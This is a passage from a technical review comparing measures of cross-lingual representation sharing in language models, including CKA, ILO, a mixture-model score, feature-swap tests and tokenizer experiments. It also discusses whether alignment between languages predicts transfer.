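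*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses whole-state patching as a comparison, since it leaves a dormant part unchanged. In one test on GPT-2 Small by Makelov and colleagues, patching a single direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire feed-forward layer increased it by 8%. But a direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, so this difference alone doesn't prove an illusion. The same paper notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful.

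In Case 4, patching the common coordinate from one B input to another changes nothing, which shows that the coordinate is dormant in B. The comparison has to use two B inputs, because English inputs activate the coordinate and patching whole English states into B would not expose the problem.

A model can learn separate copies even when two languages are identical. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small models on English and a clone of English with its own set of tokens. When each made up half of the data, matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, and the model predicted text worse than one trained on half as much data in a single language. With a 90/10 split, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the rarer language did much better than it would have alone. A similarity near 0 could mean either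 a rotated copy or private coordinates, so these figures don't show which the models learned.

Some real models also have a reader they could use more. Lu and colleagues studied an intermediate step in recalling a fact, in which the relation (such as "religion") reaches the last token. At layer 16, this step occurred in 43.3% of English prompts but 32.7% of prompts in other languages. A vector designed to strengthen recall made the step more common in the other languages. The earlier result for Liquid matches Case 4 even more closely, since its text vector for emotion steers pictures despite being almost perpendicular to the image vector.

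### The scores together

CKA and mutual kNN can't distinguish any of the four cases from one another. Retrieval separates Cases 2 and 3 from Cases 1 and 4, and steering separates Cases 2 and 4 from Cases 1 and 3, so together they identify each case. Ablation is the only test that succeeds in Case 2 and no other case, and ILO fails only in Case 2.

| Measure | Case 1: rotated copy | Case 2: displaced languages | Case 3: unused copy | Case 4: unused reader |
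|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translations retrieved (MEXA) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| ILO, three neighbours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard index, English dictionary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering, transfer ratio from English to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers after patching English into B | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
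| Ablation destroys "east" and "west" in B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Claims that are true | Geometry | All four | Units, geometry, directions | Geometry; causal work only under intervention |

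## Studies that apply several measures to the same models

Real models have no known answers like those in the four artificial cases, so researchers have to judge which measures to trust by comparing the scores with something else. Three studies from 2026 each compare them with a different outcome: accuracy in languages for which the model saw no task examples, the disruption caused by swapping features between languages, and the benefit a model gets from a second language during pretraining.

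### Four scores for 21 models

Holmström and colleagues computed CKA, ANC, ILO and a mixture-model score, λ, for 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Sixteen of the models are multilingual, with five each from the BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3. The other five are OPT models, which were trained almost entirely on English.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks: reading comprehension, logical inference, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They tested it on these tasks in up to nine other languages. A model's transfer score is its average accuracy in those languages, so the score depends on both how well the model knows the languages and how much it gains from the English examples.

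The mixture-model score adapts a method that Shani and Basirat introduced in 2025. For one layer, the calculation has four steps.

1. Take 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages, and keep only the principal components needed to account for 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two.
2. Fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each language, using the mean and covariance of its tokens.
3. For each token, calculate how probable each language is, given the token's position.
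4. Count the tokens for which some other language is more probable than the token's own.

λ is the share of tokens counted in the last step. In other words, it is the error rate of a classifier that guesses a token's language from its position. If the ten languages were completely mixed, the classifier would be right one time in ten, so λ would be about 0.90. The researchers report each model's highest value across layers.

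The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the transfer scores. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

| Measure | All 21 models | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | p-value, shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

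For the last column, they shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times among models of the same family and counted how often the correlation was at least as high as the real one. This keeps the differences between families, so a low p-value means the measure also helps rank models within a family. Only ILO has a low p-value, and the correlation for ANC comes mainly from differences between families.

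### Why λ misses XGLM

The measures disagree most clearly about XGLM.

| Model | λ | ILO | ANC | Transfer score | Components kept for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |

XGLM-4.5B shares as little as the English-trained OPT-6.7B when measured by λ, although its transfer score is much closer to that of BLOOM-7.1B. The low λ is correct in the sense that a classifier given 1,702 dimensions can nearly always tell XGLM's languages apart, but the same is true of the models with a high λ. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a text's language from the full activations, and the probes were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model.

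In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe limited to the two main components did no better than chance, but a probe on all the other dimensions was 96–99% accurate. The languages are therefore as easy to tell apart in Qwen3 as in XGLM, but the first step of the calculation discards the dimensions that distinguish them. Suppose two coordinates have a variance of 49 each and a third, which encodes the language, has a variance of 1. The first two account for 99% of the variance, so the calculation drops the third, and the languages then appear completely mixed. The value of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B is what complete mixing would give.

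The same problem can make a model seem to change more than it did. After instruction tuning, the λ of BLOOM-560M rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37 and its CKA and ANC barely changed. At the layer where λ was highest, the calculation kept 20 components before tuning and two afterwards. Some of the rise in λ may therefore come from the loss of dimensions rather than from greater sharing.

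### How strong is the case for ILO?

Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the main measure of sharing, though they don't claim to have validated it. Models in a family have similar training data and architecture, so the 21 models provide closer to five independent comparisons. The evidence is also only a correlation between ILO and transfer, and more varied training data could improve both without either one affecting the other.

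ILO also resembles the outcome it predicts. A classifier trained on English activations is more likely to work in French if the French activations lie among the English ones, and ILO measures this kind of mixing. The researchers point out that λ also measures mixing but predicts transfer much less well. But λ often measures mixing in only two dimensions, so we can't conclude much from its weaker predictions about the resemblance between ILO and transfer.

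The result within families is hard to separate from model size. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with every increase in size. The only exception is XGLM, where transfer correlates at 0.90 with size and −0.10 with ILO, based on the published accuracies. The figure of 0.84 in the table controls for size, but it covers all 21 models, so differences between families affect it strongly. No test in the study controls for size and family together. The p-value of 0.014 is also one of four, and correcting for multiple tests would raise it to about 0.056.

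ILO's poor result in XGLM is largely due to the family's biggest model, which has the lowest ILO (0.24) but the highest transfer score (0.60). The researchers measured ILO before fine-tuning but accuracy after it. When they measured ILO again after fine-tuning, it had risen by 0.18 to 0.29 in this model, depending on the task. Such a large change is unusual, since the median across all models and tasks was only about 0.02.

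Anisotropy may affect ILO too. Subtracting the overall mean changed the scores by at most 0.010, so a shared offset doesn't explain them. But subtracting the mean leaves the dominant dimensions of Qwen3 and SmolLM3 in place. Recomputing ILO without those dimensions would show how much they affect it. The choice of inputs also matters. When the researchers averaged each sentence's tokens first, the correlation with transfer was 0.93, but subtracting the mean changed the scores by up to 0.127.

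CKA may have predicted transfer poorly partly because the version used here doesn't correct for chance. Its chance level is probably higher for OPT, whose variance is spread over thousands of dimensions, than for Qwen3, where two dimensions dominate. This may inflate OPT's scores relative to Qwen3's, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the dimension counts are for tokens and CKA uses sentence averages. Debiased CKA, which corrects for chance, might predict transfer better.

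The best measure also depends on whether the aim is to rank models or languages. Holmström and colleagues repeated the analysis within each model to test whether languages with higher scores had better transfer.

| Measure | Median correlation across languages within a model |
|---|---|
| ANC with English | 0.77 |
| ILO | 0.68 |
| CKA with English | 0.47 |
| CKA with all the other languages | 0.32 |

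For ranking languages within a model, ANC does better than ILO, and CKA is moderately useful. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, who also ranked languages within models, found a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and transfer. All ten languages in the study by Holmström and colleagues have plenty of text online, so the two rankings of the measures may not hold for languages with little training data.

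### Swapping features between languages

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bogdanov and Huang, compares similarity scores with a causal test inside the model. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 202 for Qwen3-4B and 60 for Llama-3.2-3B. They replayed the solutions and recorded the residual stream at layers where CKA between languages was high.

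At each of 78 layers, they trained two dictionaries that allow 128 active features per token. One was an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The other, a contrastive dictionary, had an extra term in its training loss that rewards similar features for activations from the same problem. For activation i, the term is

−log [Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / 0.1)],

where s is the cosine similarity between two sets of feature strengths, j runs over the other activations from the same problem, and k runs over all other activations in the batch. The term is small when activations from one problem resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, whatever their language or position in the solution.

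To test whether features in two languages are interchangeable, the researchers paired tokens at the same distance from the end of, for example, the German and French solutions. In the German run, they set the features active at both tokens to their French strengths. They left all other features unchanged, along with the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities for the next token after the reasoning, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They divided this by the number of swapped features to get the disruption per feature. A lower value is supposed to mean that the features are more interchangeable.

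| Model | Active features in common, ordinary dictionary | Average rise in CKA, contrastive dictionary | Layers where the contrastive dictionary lowered disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

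The contrastive dictionary raised CKA at nearly every layer but reduced disruption at only half of them. Llama had the largest rise in CKA and a mixed result in the causal test. The model and its activations are the same under both dictionaries. CKA rose because the researchers computed it on the feature strengths, which the new training loss had made more alike.

The Gemma results also show that languages can share many features without those features being interchangeable. The languages shared about 90% of their active features, but swapping the strengths of those features changed the most likely next token in about a third of cases, even with the ordinary dictionary.

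### Interchangeable or unimportant?

Swapping a feature that has no effect on the output causes no disruption, so a low score could mean that the features are unimportant. Adding such features also lowers the average. If ten features cause a total disruption of 0.10, the score is 0.010. If the dictionary then yields another ten common features that have no effect, the score falls to 0.005, although the first ten are no more interchangeable.

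Something like this happened at the layers where languages shared less than 15% of features. The contrastive dictionary raised the average number of shared features there from 15 to 31. Total disruption rose from 0.20 to 0.30, but disruption per feature fell slightly, from 0.0124 to 0.0114. The improvement is more convincing at the layers where languages shared 15–60% of features, which are mostly from Qwen, because total disruption fell from 0.43 to 0.25 while the number of swapped features rose from 53 to 77.

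Bogdanov and Huang used two other donors as controls at seven layers. One was a solution to a different problem, and the other had the right features but with their strengths shuffled. The table gives the disruption per feature for four of the comparisons.

| Model, layer and dictionary | Same problem, another language | Different problem | Shuffled strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29, contrastive | 0.0044 | 0.0071 | 0.0111 |
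| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 24, contrastive | 0.0026 | 0.0032 | 0.0064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 21, ordinary | 0.0088 | 0.0081 | 0.0645 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3, contrastive | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

In Qwen, the disruption depends on which problem the swapped features come from, which is good evidence that the output depends on these features and that their strengths carry some information about the problem. In Phi, the three scores are almost the same, so the low disruption probably means that the features do little. In Gemma, shuffling the strengths multiplies the disruption by seven, so the features are important, but swapping in features from another problem disrupts the output no more than swapping in features from the same problem. Those features would be interchangeable between languages even if they represented nothing about the problem.

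The controls were more disruptive than the real donor in 25 of 28 comparisons, but those 25 include a difference as small as 0.0010 versus 0.0011 in Phi. Even in Qwen3-1.7B, a donor from a different problem was only 23% more disruptive than the real one. These small differences are consistent with the features that the researchers found most reliably across languages, many of which respond to the punctuation that ends the reasoning or to the verb that introduces the answer.

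The controls also don't show why the contrastive dictionary did better in Qwen. It reconstructs activations less accurately, and whatever it fails to reconstruct stays in the original language during the swap. It may therefore cause less disruption because the swap changes less of the activation. At layers 16 and 19 of Qwen3-1.7B, its reconstruction error was three to four times that of the ordinary dictionary, and disruption per feature fell by more than 90%. At the two layers in between, which the researchers don't list among those with unusually poor reconstruction, it fell by less than half. Comparing each swap with a random change of the same length would test this explanation.

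When the researchers patched standardised activations instead of raw ones, the results reversed at three of the four layers they retested in Llama and Phi. Neither Qwen result reversed. The test sets for Llama and Phi had only about ten problems each.

The study doesn't usefully measure how much disruption to expect from swapping features within one language, because its same-language control swaps a solution with itself, which causes no disruption by design. Swapping features between two different English solutions of the same problem would give a fairer reference point.

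### Changing only the tokenizer

Both of these studies used existing models, which differ in many ways at once. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) instead trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each and varied the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. They trained 23 of the models on a single language and 16 on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese.

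Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, but the researchers built them from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. With 419 languages, the vocabulary has few entries for Arabic, so the tokenizer breaks Arabic words into many small pieces. Arabic gets a much larger share of the vocabulary when there are only two languages.

Better vocabulary allocation generally raised MEXA in the first nine of the 16 layers. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. In the later layers, MEXA was high with every tokenizer. Chinese was a partial exception, since its score in the early layers fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two.

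The researchers also tested whether the models store facts in the same neurons in both languages. They took questions that a model answered correctly in English and, for example, French, and selected the 100 feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. Then they set one group of neurons to zero and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct French answer. The causal ablation transfer rate is

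(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own),

where d_cross is the drop after removing the neurons found in English, and d_own is the drop after removing those found in French. Each b is the drop after removing neurons found in the same language for a different fact.

Suppose removing the English neurons lowers the log-probability of the French answer by 6, removing the French neurons lowers it by 8, and removing neurons for other facts lowers it by 4 in both cases. The rate is then (6 − 4)/(8 − 4), or 0.5. The subtraction matters because removing neurons for other facts lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7 in the real models. Removing 100 random neurons lowered it by less than 0.02, so a random control would have made almost any group of fact neurons look specific to its fact.

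For French, the rate rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one. It also rose for Arabic, from 0.10 to 0.33, and for German, from 0.51 to 0.61, but showed no clear trend for Chinese. In German, the damage from removing the English neurons fell, and the rate rose because the damage from removing the German neurons fell by a larger proportion. For example, if the damage from removing the English neurons falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and the damage from removing the German neurons falls from 4.0 to 2.0, the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the effect across languages shrinks by 40%.

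A falling denominator means that the German answer depends less on the 100 neurons found in German, perhaps because the model spreads the fact over more neurons or has a backup. The rate measures the effect of the other language's neurons relative to the effect of the language's own, so it is hard to interpret without both values. The selected neurons overlapped more in German when the model used the five-language tokenizer than when it used the 419-language one, which is some separate evidence of greater sharing.

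Better tokenizers also produced better models, which alone could explain the higher alignment. When the researchers controlled for the models' prediction quality or factual accuracy, about three-quarters of the effect on MEXA and about half to two-thirds of the effect on the ablation rate remained.

### Greater alignment, unchanged transfer

To measure transfer during pretraining, von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a model that had learned only one of its languages. If L₁ is the monolingual model's prediction loss on French text and L₂ the bilingual model's, then

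transfer = (L₁ − L₂) / L₁.

Both models had seen about 11 billion French tokens, and the bilingual one had also seen the same number of English tokens. The researchers measured loss per byte of text, because losses per token aren't comparable between tokenizers that split text differently. The table averages the results over the four language pairs.

| Languages in the tokenizer | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
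|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Transfer from English was slightly higher with the worst tokenizer than with the best, and transfer into English was slightly lower. The differences between tokenizers were not statistically significant in either direction. The language pair mattered more than the tokenizer. With every tokenizer, French benefited most from English, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese did worse with English than without it.

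These percentages are net effects. A second language can teach a model something useful while competing for its limited capacity, and that competition could hide a small benefit from higher alignment. The tokenizer changed alignment mostly in the early layers, so if transfer depends on the later layers, which were already well aligned, the experiment hardly varied the alignment that matters. The experiment covers one model size and one training run per setting, though the pattern appeared in all four language pairs.

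### Does alignment bring transfer?

Holmström and colleagues rank existing models by their accuracy in a language, while von Rad and colleagues change one factor and measure how much English helps compared with no English. Because the studies make different comparisons and measure different outcomes, their results don't necessarily conflict, although they seem to.

Suppose a better tokenizer raises alignment from 0.6 to 0.8, and raises German accuracy from 50% to 55% in both monolingual and bilingual models. Alignment would then correlate with German accuracy, even though English contributed nothing to the improvement. The result was somewhat similar in the tokenizer study, where replacing the 419-language tokenizer with the five-language one raised average accuracy on German benchmarks by 5.2 points, with no clear change in transfer. A correlation like the one for ILO could arise in the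 same way.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, measured alignment and transfer separately in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, with the moves written in artificial languages. In the simplest kind of language, each of the 64 squares has its own token. Two such languages describe the same games but have no tokens in common.

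The study measured alignment by training a probe to reconstruct the board from activations in one language and applying it to the other. The probe identified 53% of the squares correctly, little better than guessing that every square is empty, which would be right about 46% of the time over a full game. When two moves had the same token in both languages, accuracy rose to 97%. With languages that split a move into several tokens, it took four shared moves to reach the same accuracy.

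Hua and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a wider range of games in only one language and checked for improvement in the other. Even models with well-aligned representations showed no transfer. Transfer appeared when the researchers trained the models to predict moves in one common set of output tokens, whatever the input language.

Differences in output format might help reconcile the results of the larger studies. Holmström and colleagues gave every model a new output layer for each task, with the same set of answers in every language, such as the three labels for logical inference. Von Rad and colleagues measured how well a model predicts French or Arabic text, which requires it to produce the right words in that language. Alignment may help when the answers are the same in every language, because what the model learns about choosing an answer in English then applies directly to other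 languages. Neither study tested this explanation.

Other work doesn't settle the question. According to von Rad and colleagues, Gaschi and colleagues (2023) found that alignment and transfer are positively correlated, while Veitsman and colleagues (2026) found that improving alignment doesn't necessarily improve transfer to tasks. The second result would count against the explanation based on output format if those tasks had the same answers in every language. So far, comparisons of existing models tend to show a link, but experiments that raise alignment tend not to show a benefit. A common cause of alignment and transfer, such as more or better training data, would produce both results.

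### Sorting the disagreements

Some of these conflicts arise because the measures capture different properties, some are artefacts of the calculation, and some arise because the studies use the word "transfer" for different things.

| Conflicting results | Most likely source | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| CKA is related to transfer across languages but hardly at all across models. | Different questions, perhaps with an artefact of chance scores | Repeat the comparison of models with debiased CKA |
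| XGLM scores near zero on λ but high on ILO. | Artefact of discarding dimensions | Keep the same number of components in every model |
| Gemma's languages have most active features in common, but swapping their strengths disrupts the output. | Different questions | Swap features between two English solutions of one problem |
| At layers with few common features, disruption per feature falls while total disruption rises. | Artefact of the denominator | Compare swaps with random changes of the same length |
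| The German ablation rate rises while damage across languages falls. | Artefact of the denominator, at least in part | Report the numerator and denominator separately |
| ILO predicts transfer across models, but raising MEXA leaves transfer unchanged. | Different outcomes, and correlation as opposed to intervention | Fine-tune the models from the tokenizer study on English tasks |

The last check would take fairly little work, because von Rad and colleagues have published their models. Researchers could fine-tune the bilingual models on an English task with common answer labels and test them in the partner language. They would also need to fine-tune the monolingual models on the task in that language, to measure how much of any improvement comes from the tokenizer alone. If the better-aligned bilingual models improved more than the monolingual ones, that would be evidence that alignment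 helps a model apply what it learned in English. If both improved equally, better knowledge of the partner language would be the simpler explanation.
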